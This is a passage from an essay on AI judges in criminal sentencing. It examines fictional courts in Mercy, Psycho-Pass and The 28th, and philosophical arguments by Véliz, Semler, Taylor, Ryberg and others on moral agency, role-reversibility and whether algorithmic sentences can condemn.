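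The wider world of the collection makes Blythe's position worse. According to the University at Buffalo's *Science Fiction of Walter Mosley*, the Supreme Court in that world has ruled that constitutional rights don't protect anyone who challenges the system. A defendant who demanded a proper hearing as a constitutional right would be challenging the system, and so would lose the right by claiming it. Film Review Central's *Masters of Science Fiction* describes the television version, in which the defendant insists on a jury and gets one made up of the disembodied brains or souls of the dead. He can at least argue with them, but they are not quite his peers because none of them will ever have to stand trial.

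### *Mercy*: ninety minutes to prove innocence

In *Mercy* (2026), AI judges try people for violent crimes in the Los Angeles of 2029. Chris Raven, a detective who championed the new court, is strapped to a chair, accused of murdering his wife. The police found her blood on his clothes, and a doorbell camera filmed him at their home shortly before she died. The AI judge, Maddox, puts the probability of his guilt at 97.5%. He has ninety minutes to bring it down to 92%, which the court treats as reasonable doubt, or the chair will kill him with a blast of sound. In the meantime he can search the phones, cameras and files connected to the city's network.

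The presumption of innocence combines a standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it convicts, with a burden of proof, which determines who has to prove the case. Maddox's 92% threshold in the film is slightly stricter than the one implied by taking William Blackstone's ratio literally. Blackstone, an eighteenth-century jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting one innocent person is exactly as bad as freeing ten guilty ones, a court should convict whenever guilt is more than ten times as likely as innocence, which means a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. At 92%, guilt is 11.5 times as likely as innocence (0.92 ÷ 0.08). Many people would want a court to be surer than that before killing anyone.

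The court in *Mercy* puts the burden of proof on the defendant. An ordinary court frees a defendant who says nothing unless the prosecution proves its case, but this one executes anyone in Raven's chair who does nothing. If 400 defendants all start with Raven's score and the score is accurate, 390 are guilty and 10 are innocent. If half the innocent ones find the evidence they need in time, and none of the guilty ones fakes any, the court kills 395 people, five of them innocent. If the innocent ones find nothing, it kills all ten of them. The number of wrongful deaths depends on how well innocent people can investigate a crime while tied to a chair. Raven is a trained detective with a partner outside who follows up his leads, and a frightened eighteen-year-old would have neither advantage.

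Any defendant facing blood and video evidence has to answer it or expect to lose, wherever the burden of proof formally lies. But the burden also affects what people look for before the trial. The 97.5% score came from a file compiled before anyone had followed up on the chemicals missing from Nicole Raven's workplace, or the stranger who had hidden in the family's basement. Those facts came out only because her husband went looking. A prosecutor who had to prove the case would have had a reason to look first. When only one side has searched for evidence, that is part of the reason a score is high.

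The court gives Raven more investigative power than almost any real defendant has. This benefit is a good argument for giving defendants such tools, but a court could provide them without reversing the burden of proof.

The presumption also determines what happens when the system fails. AIs in the film may not take a human life, so the timer on the chair runs outside Maddox's control, and Maddox can only unlock the chair before it reaches zero. The rule against killing protects nobody here, because the designers set the chair to kill unless Maddox acts. Maddox clears Raven, who stays in the chair to keep using the court's access. A truck then crashes into the building and knocks out the network. The system has to restart, and it releases him just before the timer runs out. Had it taken longer, the court would have executed a man it had acquitted. In a court that presumes innocence, a breakdown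 leaves the accused unpunished.

David Webb, the first person the court executed, was innocent. When the murder took place, he was talking to his brother on a phone that was nowhere near the scene. Raven's partner, Jaq Diallo, removed the phone from the evidence and threw it in a river, because she wanted the first AI verdict to be a conviction that proved the system worked. Without that evidence, Maddox could have calculated the probability of guilt correctly and still reached the wrong verdict. A human jury might also have convicted Webb on the same evidence, but an ordinary murder case takes months, and in that time somebody might have checked the phone company's records or listened to the brother, whom the police ignored. By the time Maddox reopens the case, Webb is dead and can't be released.

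If Raven had been guilty, the reversed burden of proof would less clearly have wronged him. The presumption of innocence is mainly there to protect innocent people, and guilty people get it too because a court can't tell in advance who is guilty. The right to be heard is different, because we seem to owe it to Blythe even if he is a murderer.

### *Psycho-Pass*: a penalty before any crime

*Psycho-Pass* began as a television series in 2012. It is set in a future Japan run by a network called the Sibyl System, where scanners across the city read everyone's mental state. Siddiqui (2026) explains in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* that each citizen has a Crime Coefficient, a number that rates their propensity to commit crimes. People whose number is too high become "latent criminals". Police point a weapon called a Dominator at them, which paralyses or kills them depending on the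 number.

This isn't punishment in the sense used so far, since a latent criminal need not have committed any crime. The best defence would be an analogy with quarantine. A state may isolate someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, as long as it doesn't blame him and lets him go when he recovers. Sibyl claims the same permission to act early, but it also uses the word "criminal" for the people it picks out, and other characters call those who work for the police "hunting dogs". The analogy also couldn't justify killing latent criminals.

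In the first episode, a man decides to go ahead with his crime because Sibyl has already determined his future. His intended victim is so distressed that her own coefficient rises, and she becomes a target too. An inspector, Akane Tsunemori, saves her by paralysing the colleague who would have shot her. The coefficient evidently responds to fear as well as dangerousness, and this woman needs help.

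Tsunemori later makes a practice of calming people until their numbers fall far enough for the weapon only to stun them. If an officer can lower a coefficient by talking to someone, then the number depends partly on what the police do next, and it can't justify killing the person before they have tried. The opposite can happen as well. Siddiqui notes that some people give up once they have the label and commit crimes they might otherwise have avoided. In the records, each of those crimes would count as a correct prediction. (A later case covers the risk scores that real courts and prisons use.)

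Shogo Makishima, the villain of the first season, commits several murders while his coefficient stays low, so the weapon won't fire at him. A court that judged deeds could convict him on the evidence. Judging people by their dispositions therefore lets a murderer go unpunished, as well as endangering a woman who has done nothing.

Sibyl is secretly a network of human brains from people who, like Makishima, had criminal minds that the scanners couldn't detect. Siddiqui hesitates to call it an artificial intelligence, so the usual doubts about whether a machine can judge may not apply to it. The secrecy still seems to matter, because a defendant can't object that a judge is biased without knowing who the judge is. Sibyl also has a stake in its own method, because when it finds someone the method can't measure, it can recruit that person and avoid admitting the failure. It tries to recruit Makishima,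 but he refuses.

Some secrecy is harmless. Juries deliberate in private, and few people object, because everyone knows what a jury is and how its members are chosen. Sibyl's citizens, by contrast, don't know what kind of thing judges them. Most of them seem content, and Siddiqui, following Daniel Hourigan, notes that they have enough consumer freedoms that their society is hard to classify as a traditional dystopia. Sibyl therefore has a good deal of perceived legitimacy. But if people approved a judge based on a false description, their approval may not apply to the real judge, even if its scores are correct.

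In the second season, Kirito Kamui, whom surgeons rebuilt from the body parts of many other people, objects that Sibyl cannot judge itself, and he gets a Dominator pointed at the system. Siddiqui takes this as a hint of accountability, in which citizens might one day take back the authority they gave the algorithm, but concedes that citizens still play no part in it. That concession seems right, because a judge that agrees to examine itself is still not answerable to anyone else.

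The third season shows how delegation can defeat a judge that reads minds. A secret organisation called Bifrost passes its work to agents, who pass it on to civilians, often vulnerable immigrants. These civilians barely know what they are part of. Their tasks amount to a crime only in combination, and none of the people carrying them out has that crime in mind. Their mental readings never change, so Sibyl does not detect the crime.

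### Joh on how far automation should go

In Stasenko's short story *The 28th* (April 2025), Americans give up most of these protections through a constitutional amendment. A jury acquits a governor's assassin despite overwhelming evidence, and months of riots follow. In 2036 the amendment replaces judges and juries with AI agents. The company that makes them insists that the investigating, prosecuting, defending and deciding agents are independent, but they share one "brain". Before anyone is arrested, the investigating agent, Sibyl (no relation to the system in *Psycho-Pass*), can work out how the defence will argue and how the deciding agent will respond. A human judge approves the result as a formality, and there are no appeals.

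Almost every arrest ends in a guilty verdict. This could mean that Sibyl arrests only guilty people or that the court can no longer acquit anyone, and we can't tell which from the conviction rate alone. An independent appeal court might find out, but under the amendment there isn't one. Then Sibyl charges Alex Mercer, a detective who trusts it completely, with murders he didn't commit. His partner Elijah Booker, whose son is serving a life sentence that the AI imposed, helps him escape. As they leave, Alex notices that Elijah's boots look like the ones that left a print at one of the murder scenes. The only person who corrects the machine's mistake is probably the killer, so the story gives little reason to trust human judgment either.

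In *Automated Justice?*, a response to the story in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, law professor Elizabeth Joh rejects the attitudes of both detectives. Alex trusts blindly, ignoring that flawed people build AI systems and that nobody outside can see how Sibyl reaches its conclusions. Sibyl's maker is a private company with more reason to protect its market than to explain its product. Elijah is nostalgic for intuitive police work and overlooks how much manipulation and error the old methods allowed. The police also now hold more data than people could process without some automation.

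Joh recommends a "middle path" in which policymakers weigh drawbacks against benefits, keep oversight and accountability, and put values such as due process first. They should also give up the idea that AI will solve the problems of a human-made system. Some AI tools would pass this test, but society must sometimes refuse a tool, and she would refuse Sibyl. She worries that political support for such restraint may have weakened.

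As evidence that real systems go wrong, Joh cites wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition matches, error-prone gunshot detectors, and defendants who couldn't examine the algorithms used against them because companies claimed trade secrets. These cases support oversight of the tools we have, but they don't by themselves show that a much better tool should never replace a jury. Joh bases that claim more on due process than on error rates.

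She doesn't define the middle path exactly, but she gives a helpful example of a good use. Overworked public defenders could use AI to search huge quantities of police body camera video for anything that helps their clients. That would give the accused more to say in court, and the prosecution would still have the burden of proof. If a program instead analyzed the same video and gave each defendant a probability of guilt, defendants would have to argue that number down, as Raven does.

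## Can an algorithm without feelings be a moral judge?

A designer could repair most of the courts in these stories by having them hear appeals, put the burden of proof on the prosecution and tell everyone how their programs work. The programs would still feel nothing when they sent someone to prison. In *Moral zombies*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that a thing without feelings cannot be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. If she is right, a repaired court's judge would lack the capacity to judge. We would need a separate argument to settle whether it would also lack the right to judge.

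### Why feeling might matter

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves exactly as we do, but has no experiences. Philosophers use zombies to argue that the universe is not entirely physical. Véliz imagines a moral version, which gives to charity, protects vulnerable people and sometimes betrays them, all without sympathy or guilt. Real algorithms resemble us only in particular tasks, such as choosing job candidates or estimating the chance that someone will commit a crime, so she calls them something like "functional" moral zombies. Her argument that they cannot be moral agents runs roughly as follows:

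1. Algorithms are not sentient, which means that they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Véliz admits that she can't prove this, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she sees too little evidence for the opposite view and puts the burden of proof on anyone who holds it. She suspects that feeling may require a living body.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. What we call its values are items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each.
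3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot carries a woman's heavy shopping, her aching arms are not its reason, because it has no wish to relieve them and no idea how they feel. It has followed an instruction.
4. Autonomy, in the sense that matters to morality, means governing oneself in response to reasons and by values of one's own. Algorithms therefore lack it. Some of them find customers for nearly worthless colleges by looking for poor people who click on adverts for payday loans, and they can't ask themselves whether to stop.
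5. Accountability means recognising other people's claims and being open to blame for ignoring them. This takes some sense of what it is like to suffer harm, so algorithms lack it too.
6. A moral agent must be both autonomous and accountable, so no algorithm is a moral agent.

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs without human help, but a tornado also runs without human help and is not a moral agent. Véliz considers eight meanings of autonomy that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished and keeps only self-government and responsiveness to reasons. She cares more about accountability, because the practical reason to ask who is a moral agent is to know whom to blame when something goes wrong.

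Courtney's judge gave him credit for remorse. On this account, she could see why remorse matters partly because she knows what guilt is like, whereas a program could only take months off his sentence when it detected signs of remorse. Grayhorse trusted SuperMAX because it "knows what it's like to be a person". Véliz would agree that a judge needs some of this knowledge, but would deny that SuperMAX had any.

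To support her case, she wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. That observation is less convincing now that people argue with chatbots every day and the chatbots often change their answers. This doesn't refute her, because the words of an argument can change a program's output without the argument mattering to anything. But we can no longer tell a program from a judge by checking whether arguments change its answers, so her case now depends more on the claim about feeling.

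A critic might say that behaving like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Véliz doubts that programs will ever behave well enough, because programmers can only give them substitutes for moral reasons. A robot ordered never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and no list of exceptions will cover every new case. Sentencing guidelines have a similar weakness, which is why judges sometimes go beyond them, as both courts did with Wall. But this answer is about competence, so better programs would weaken it.

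She puts more weight on the practical worry that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design, commission and supervise them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. Blaming an algorithm also doesn't have to reduce the blame on those people, just as a court that convicts a company can convict its directors too.

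### Companies feel nothing either

Companies look like a counterexample, because we hold them responsible for what they do without thinking they have feelings. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents in their own right, whose responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members, and that this supports making companies liable even under criminal law. List (2021) tentatively extends the idea to machines, which might under certain conditions be responsible agents in the way that companies are. He brings in consciousness to discuss moral status rather than responsibility. If artificial systems ever became conscious, there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, but he calls that very hypothetical for now.

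List starts from a modest notion of agency, which Altehenger and Menges (2024) adopt in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A program might meet these conditions without feeling anything. Toddlers and many animals meet them too, as Altehenger and Menges point out, so an agent of this kind doesn't automatically deserve blame.

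Altehenger and Menges still think we have some reason to blame AI systems, because blame can be useful, for example by changing how its target behaves. Such blame couldn't give retributivists what they want, since it is hard to see how it could harm a system that has no experiences. Véliz could accept that blaming AI systems is useful without giving up her argument, because blame might improve a system that is not guilty of anything. Altehenger and Menges themselves distinguish between whether blaming a system is useful and whether the system is blameworthy.

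In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) points out another limit of the comparison, which is that companies contain people. When an oil company pollutes the sea, the company can't feel terrible about it, but one of its directors can. Companies therefore cast doubt on the claim that a responsible agent must itself have feelings, but they don't show that an agent with no feeling anywhere inside it could be responsible. A program that ran a court alone would be such an agent. The comparison is also limited because companies appear in court as defendants but aren't asked to serve on juries.

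### Agents without consciousness

Semler tries to show that even an agent with no feeling inside it could be a moral agent. This puts her at odds with Véliz, who was one of her two supervisors. Her claim concerns phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience. She takes the four abilities that a moral agent most plausibly needs and argues that each could exist without it:

- Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but many of these have no particular feel. A traveller can pack her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without there being anything it is like to believe it.
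- Having moral concepts means being able to use them correctly. Someone who has never lost a loved one can still have the concept of grief.
- Responding to moral reasons means noticing, for example, that a shortcut would injure a bystander, counting that against the shortcut, and choosing another path. People sometimes do this coolly, or while their feelings pull them the wrong way.
- Understanding morality means grasping why an act is wrong, explaining it, and applying the explanation to unfamiliar cases.

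If this is right, a complete zombie would be a moral agent, which is exactly what Véliz denies.

The two disagree most sharply over whether anyone can understand harm without ever having felt any. Semler says that a person who has never been a refugee can still grasp why being one matters morally. Drawing on the philosopher Lidal Dror, she suggests that the fact and severity of a harm matter more than exactly how it felt. Véliz already accepts part of this. She says that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, provided they have felt some pain themselves. Judges rely on the same ability when they decide how many months in prison an offence deserves, since few of them have been to prison.

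But all the people in Semler's examples have felt something. The examples show that people can understand well beyond their own experience, but not whether a being that had never felt anything could understand morality. That question is hard to settle because we have never met a being that clearly understands morality and has clearly never felt anything.

For existing machines, the dispute makes little practical difference. Semler argues that current AI systems are not moral agents either, because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and show only minimal moral competence. Part of her evidence is that language models did badly on a test of moral knowledge. Newer models could do better, but that wouldn't refute her argument about mental states.

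The dispute would matter more to a government considering a future machine as a judge. On Semler's account, the government should question the machine about unfamiliar cases and examine how well it justifies its answers. On Véliz's account, the government would have to find out whether the machine can feel, and there is no agreed test for that.

### Does a judge have to be a moral agent?

Even if no program is a moral agent, a legislature might still let one set sentences, because statutes are not moral agents either and they already fix penalties. English law, for example, requires a life sentence for every adult convicted of murder, whatever the judge thinks the murderer deserves. To conclude that a program may not decide sentences because it is not a moral agent, we need a further premise, perhaps that only a moral agent may decide what a particular person deserves.

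Véliz concludes that when an algorithm does harm, responsibility lies with the people who made and supervised it. A legislature could fully agree and still appoint a sentencing program, with a minister to answer for its mistakes.

List seems to accept arrangements of this sort. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his work, he would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers the liability to someone else. A transfer agreement doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent. The comment objects that requiring designers to make a machine moral is too demanding, and that transfer agreements fill the gap in responsibility only where we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Sentencing adds another difficulty, because an insurer can compensate a man for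 a year he should not have spent in prison, but compensating him doesn't explain why anyone thought he deserved it.

A defender of the premise can reply that members of Parliament made the decision, not the statute, and that they are moral agents who could consider how grave murder is before they voted. This seems right, and it suggests a more exact version of the premise, that some moral agent must have made the value judgment. A program would satisfy this version if officials had written down how many months to add for racing and subtract for remorse, since the program would then be a statute in another format. It would not if it had inferred those numbers from thousands of past sentences, because judges decided each case but nobody decided that the overall pattern was right. Officials could fix this by examining and adopting the numbers, if the program were simple enough to examine.

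Our reactions to human judges don't clearly support either version of the premise. Véliz follows philosophers who hold that psychopaths aren't full moral agents because psychopaths feel no remorse or sympathy. Suppose we learned that a judge who had sentenced people carefully for twenty years was a psychopath. We might want to remove him, but few people would say all his sentences had been illegitimate.

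### Weizenbaum and McCarthy, 1976

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asserted something like the missing premise in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He held that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as judging, even if they can do them. He reports that John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and answered that there is nothing, but Weizenbaum thought that even asking the question was obscene.

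His provisional reason was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom. His permanent reason was that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, however much it learned. Véliz's argument could be read as a more careful version of the second reason, in which the capacity for pain and pleasure is what separates people from computers.

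McCarthy replied the same year in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He found the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. He had a point, because a legislator who is told only that machine judgment is obscene can't tell whether the ban covers just prison sentences or parking charges too.

But McCarthy's question doesn't answer Weizenbaum, because it is only about what judges know. The neighbour with the cellar knew as much as the court did.

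### Deciding for the right reasons

According to Semler, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 discussion of autonomous weapons that morality sometimes requires a person to act with the right intentions, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

Two judges might each send a dangerous driver to prison for 18 months, one because she thinks he deserves it and the other because she dislikes his accent. Even if 18 months happens to be the correct sentence, the second driver has a complaint. But his case bothers us because the judge had a bad reason. A program has no contempt for anyone, so the example doesn't show that deciding for no reason is as bad as deciding for a bad one.

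The argument also depends on who is acting. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser insist that an autonomous weapon makes decisions, as no bullet or landmine does. Semler replies that a hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind and is still not an agent. If she is right, only the people who deploy a sentencing program are acting, and they may have excellent reasons, such as wanting to treat similar offenders alike. Those are reasons for using the program, though, and the driver wants to know the reason for his 18 months. The premise would have to require that somebody has a moral reason for each individual sentence. (The next case asks whether a judge who signs whatever a program recommends has one, and whether the decision is then really hers.)

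Semler's own argument for keeping such decisions with moral agents concerns the person affected. In her example, an executive called Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees and can leave the choice to her assistant or to an AI system. Semler stipulates that either would choose correctly and offer good justifications, but she still thinks it wrong to use the system because that turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. If the assistant unfairly dismisses an employee, Fabiana, he wrongs her and she can demand an apology from him. If the system picks her, she is harmed in the same way as someone knocked over by the wind. She can complain that Camilla used a machine, but her real grievance is that she lost her job.

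Semler concludes that nobody should delegate high-stakes or difficult moral decisions to AI systems that are not moral agents, although the person affected may sometimes waive the objection. A prison sentence is clearly high-stakes. But her argument fits an office better than a court, because a prisoner can often get a sentence changed without showing that the judge wronged him, as Jode did using a new report. Human appeal judges could correct a program's mistakes in the same way, and if they upheld a sentence unfairly, the prisoner could accuse them of wronging him. Semler's objection would still apply fully to sentences that no human reviews.

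### Judges who could stand trial themselves

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from democracy rather than moral agency. They hold that the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a burglar could one day be the accused, which should make her think "there but for the grace of God". Being liable to judgment also makes her verdict part of how a people governs itself. A machine is never at risk of being tried, and neither were the dead jurors in the television version of "Little Brother". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

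This premise rules out present-day machine judges even without Véliz's argument. It would also exclude a machine with deep feelings if no court could put it on trial. Her argument becomes relevant again when we ask what trying a machine would involve. She says that locking a robot in a cell might make an interesting show but wouldn't punish it, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. List, quoted by Altehenger and Menges, has suggested backing an AI system with assets or insurance so that it, or its legal representatives, can pay fines. This would make the system a defendant of a sort, but a judge that risks only a fine is not in the same position as a person it sends to prison. If role-reversibility requires a judge to face the same punishments as the people it sentences, and Véliz is right about what punishment takes, then only a machine that can suffer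 could qualify.

Human judges don't meet the condition perfectly either. A prosperous seventy-year-old judge is very unlikely to be tried for street racing, and no judge will ever again be young enough for a youth court. But the law still applies to all of them, and that may be enough.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. A democracy could then need role-reversibility from human judges but not from machines. One such end might be to stop officials from imposing burdens they will never have to bear. Voters and legislators who are all subject to a sentencing program and can change it would have a reason to keep it from being cruel, even though the program itself cannot be punished.

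Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, maintain that the case for human judgment would hold even if machines produced better results in every respect. They now connect it with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. A program could shorten sentences, for example by taking off three months whenever a defendant has a dying mother. But every such defendant would then be entitled to the reduction, so we would call it a rule, and we would call a reduction given at random luck. Mercy seems to need someone who could have insisted on the full sentence and chose not to, perhaps because she could imagine herself as the defendant.

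But a judge who is free to show mercy can also reserve it for people who remind her of herself. The objection that AI judges cannot show mercy also applies to some laws that bind human judges. In England, a judge sentencing a murderer can set a shorter minimum term, but she must impose a life sentence. Anyone who rejects AI judges on this ground should have some objection to that law as well.

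## Judge Joe: a judge who always follows the algorithm

A court can keep a human judge and still let a program choose the sentences. Whether this answers the objections to machine judges depends on what the judge adds by signing the program's decisions. Isaac Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, uses two imaginary judges to examine this. Judge Judy weighs each case and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by ProTRACTOR ("Program that Really Accurately Calculates Threats or Retribution"), which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right one. Joe could overrule the program but never does, so his court is at the second of the four degrees of delegation, where a human always follows the machine.

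Taylor doesn't think many real judges behave like Joe. He uses the extreme case partly because automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, may bring judges closer to Joe than we would expect. The extreme case also isolates how Joe reaches his sentences, since anything wrong with his court must lie there if the two judges' sentences are equally good.

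The assumption that the program sentences as well as Judy is a large one. To satisfy retributivists, a program would have to work out how premeditation, harm and motive combine to make one crime worse than another, and Taylor thinks we may be a long way from building one that can. It would also be hard to show that such a program was as good as Judy. *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing* (2025) examines this problem, and the next case returns to it. Taylor makes the assumption so that he can ask what would still be missing if it were true.

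### How a sentence condemns

Taylor answers that Joe's court may fail to condemn anyone. He starts from Feinberg, who held that punishment conventionally expresses resentment, indignation and disapproval, felt either by the punisher or by the people in whose name he punishes. Feinberg thought that a state that condemns a crime publicly disowns it, upholds the law and clears innocent people of blame. If the state leaves a terrible crime unpunished, it can seem to condone the crime on behalf of every citizen. Taylor is especially concerned with victims, whose self-respect may depend on seeing that their community takes their rights seriously.

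Feinberg wrote about punishment, while Taylor focuses on the earlier moment when a judge chooses the sentence. A judge who chooses a term near the maximum, and explains that the defendant showed no remorse or ignored public safety, tells everyone in court how bad the crime was compared with others of its kind. Taylor puts this message in Robert Nozick's words, "this is how wrong what you did was". Even a judge who gives no explanation conveys some of this message, because people can compare the term with others.

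This change of focus lets Taylor avoid the usual objection to expressive theories, that a public statement could condemn offenders without putting them in prison, because choosing and announcing a sentence doesn't itself lock anybody up. People who think that only crime reduction can justify prisons can still welcome condemnation in the courtroom as an extra benefit.

Jesper Ryberg, who replied to Taylor in 2024, doubts that condemning an offender at sentencing adds any benefit. The court has already condemned the offender by convicting him, and imprisoning him will condemn him again. A retributivist who thinks that someone deserves the condemnation carried by two years in prison needs the court only to impose the two years. A consequentialist would want evidence that condemnation at sentencing gives victims some benefit that the conviction and the punishment don't already give them. Ryberg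 finds no such evidence in Taylor's article.

He is right about the evidence. Researchers could tell some victims that a judge chose the sentence and others that a program did, then compare how strongly each group felt the community had taken their side. A later case describes experiments on how people react to AI judges. The benefit would also depend on what victims believe. If Joe kept quiet about ProTRACTOR, a victim in his court would get the same reassurance as a victim in Judy's. But that reassurance would rest on a false belief, much as public approval of Sibyl does in *Psycho-Pass*, and victims might lose it if a newspaper reported how Joe works.

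Ryberg's suggestion that the conviction is already enough is less convincing, because a conviction doesn't show an offender how wrong his conduct was. Courtney was convicted of causing serious injury by dangerous driving, and a driver who was much less to blame could have the same conviction. In Wall's case, the two courts didn't disagree about his convictions, but their sentences differed by a year and a half.

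A prison term does come in degrees, so perhaps it can convey how wrong the crime was, but this seems to depend on how the term was chosen. Suppose a court clerk drew each offender's term by lottery, and Courtney got 18 months. His conviction would still condemn him, but once he heard about the lottery, he would have no reason to treat the 18 months as anyone's opinion of his driving. Taylor suggests in passing that punishment might express very little unless a proper sentencing process came before it. Ryberg objects that Taylor gives no argument for this, but the lottery example provides one.

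ProTRACTOR is much better than a lottery because its numbers track how serious crimes are. It measures seriousness as a thermometer measures heat, reliably but without approving or disapproving. An onlooker could learn from Joe's sentences which crimes were worse, but not whether anyone disapproved of them. Taylor's premise therefore survives in a reduced form. A sentence can add a grade to the condemnation in a conviction, but the grade condemns only if someone endorses it.

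Some penal theories give sentencing a larger role. *'Responsive Penal Censure' and its Implications* (Duff, 2025) discusses Julian Roberts's view that censure should be "responsive" and "dynamic" rather than static. If Roberts is right, a conviction could hardly be all of the censure, since it settles only what the offender did. Courtney's judge also considered Courtney's remorse, which came after the offence.

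*Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell, 2025) argues that the purpose of punishment is to condemn, and that punishment is justified by expressing a fitting message. The problem is even more serious on this view. If nobody in Joe's court means anything by sentencing someone to three years rather than one, it is hard to see what justifies the extra two years.

### Why Joe's sentences may not be his

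To show that nobody stands behind Joe's sentences, Taylor uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between accountability and attributability. People are accountable for an act if we can properly praise or blame them for it. An act is attributable to them if they are its author, so that it makes sense to ask them to justify it.

Joe may be accountable for a lot. If he knew that ProTRACTOR was unreliable, Taylor would be inclined to blame him for every unjust sentence. If ProTRACTOR is as good as a competent judge, Taylor is inclined to excuse Joe for the occasional unjust sentence. Taylor admits that intuitions differ here, and he doesn't rest his argument on them.

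Taylor's argument rests on attributability. Suppose ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have discovered in advance. If Joe doesn't share that bias, the program's biased sentences wouldn't reflect his values. Joe might be able to give a defendant an excellent reason for trusting the program. But if the defendant asked why he got 18 months when the previous man got 12, Joe could only reply that the program recommended it. Taylor concludes that the decision to defer to ProTRACTOR is attributable to Joe, but the individual sentences are not.

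Joe chose the policy of following the algorithm, but that does not make the content of each decision his. Someone might object that whatever follows from a person's policy is that person's doing, and this is true of some policies. If a woman sets up a monthly payment to a hospice, every payment is her doing, even those she has forgotten about, because she chose the hospice and the amount. If she instead gives the money to a friend to spend on whatever cause he likes, she is still generous every month, but it is the friend who chooses the donkey sanctuary that gets the money in March. Joe is like the woman in the second case, because he chose to follow the algorithm and it determines what each decision will be.

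However, Judy isn't the complete author of her decisions either. Taylor cites a study in which judges were more likely to make favourable parole decisions immediately after lunch. If hunger leads Judy to add two months to a sentence, those months don't reflect her values, just as a hidden bias in ProTRACTOR doesn't reflect Joe's. Ryberg makes a related point about openness, that judges can't always tell how they reached a decision and nobody can inspect the brain processes behind it. But unlike Joe, Judy has her own reasons for the sentence. If a colleague points out the two extra months, she can see that her reasons don't support them and take them back, whereas Joe would first have to think about the case.

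### Can Joe condemn anyone?

Taylor infers that Joe's sentencing cannot condemn at all, because the sentences aren't his own. Ryberg replies by imagining both judges telling an offender, in the same words, that what he did was wrong and that he will therefore spend a year in prison. The offender and the public take both speeches as condemnation, so it is hard to say what Joe's speech lacks.

Joe's judgments might fail to condemn offenders because they lack the right attitude. Taylor describes them as empty of "reactive attitudes", the resentment and indignation with which people respond to wrongdoing. Ryberg answers that judges probably feel very little about most petty thefts and traffic offences, and sometimes pity the people they sentence. We don't usually think these judges have failed to condemn anyone. Joe may also feel more than Taylor supposes, because he learned what the offender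 did while the court was establishing guilt.

This seems right, and Taylor's case would be stronger without the point about attitudes. But Joe's feelings, if he has them, are unrelated to the length of the sentences he gives. He might be furious with a burglar he sentences to six months and barely moved by a driver he sentences to three years.

Joe's speech might instead fail to condemn the offender because the sentence doesn't come from Joe's own reasoning and values, but Ryberg gives two good counterexamples. Some countries set a fixed fine for shoplifting goods within a certain range of value. A judge who tells a shoplifter that he did wrong and then imposes that fine has surely condemned him. Many American judges opposed "three strikes" laws, which require severe sentences for repeat offenders, yet it would be odd to say that they never genuinely condemned the people they sentenced under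 those laws.

These cases show that judges can condemn someone with a sentence they didn't work out themselves, or even one they disagree with. But in both cases legislators decided how severely to treat the offence, and voters can ask them why. The cases don't show that a court can condemn someone to a particular degree when nobody has decided what that degree should be.

Ryberg's last example is a president who apologises to a minority for the state's past mistreatment of them. The right compensation is complicated to calculate, so the government leaves it to an algorithm, which may even come from a private firm. Ryberg finds it very hard to believe that this would undo the apology, and most people would probably agree. But he accepts that offering ten dollars for a very serious misdeed could make the apology look insincere. This weakens the analogy, because it implies the size of the payment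 can be part of the message.

We can bring the example closer to Joe by letting the algorithm decide how sorry the president should be. It selects "regret" for one group and "deep shame" for another, and she reads out both without considering what either group suffered. She has still apologised to both. But the group that got "regret" could fairly complain that she had no view about which injustice was worse, even if the algorithm ranked them correctly.

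Joe can similarly condemn a crime, so Taylor's conclusion is too strong. If it were true, everyone Joe sentenced, even to 18 months in prison, would be serving a mere penalty that expressed no condemnation. That is hard to believe when a court has convicted them and told them they did wrong. But Joe can't, on his own, tell one offender that his crime was worse than another's, because he has never compared the two crimes. That narrower claim survives Ryberg's objections, and it allows that someone other than Joe may have made the comparison.

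### Three principles of control

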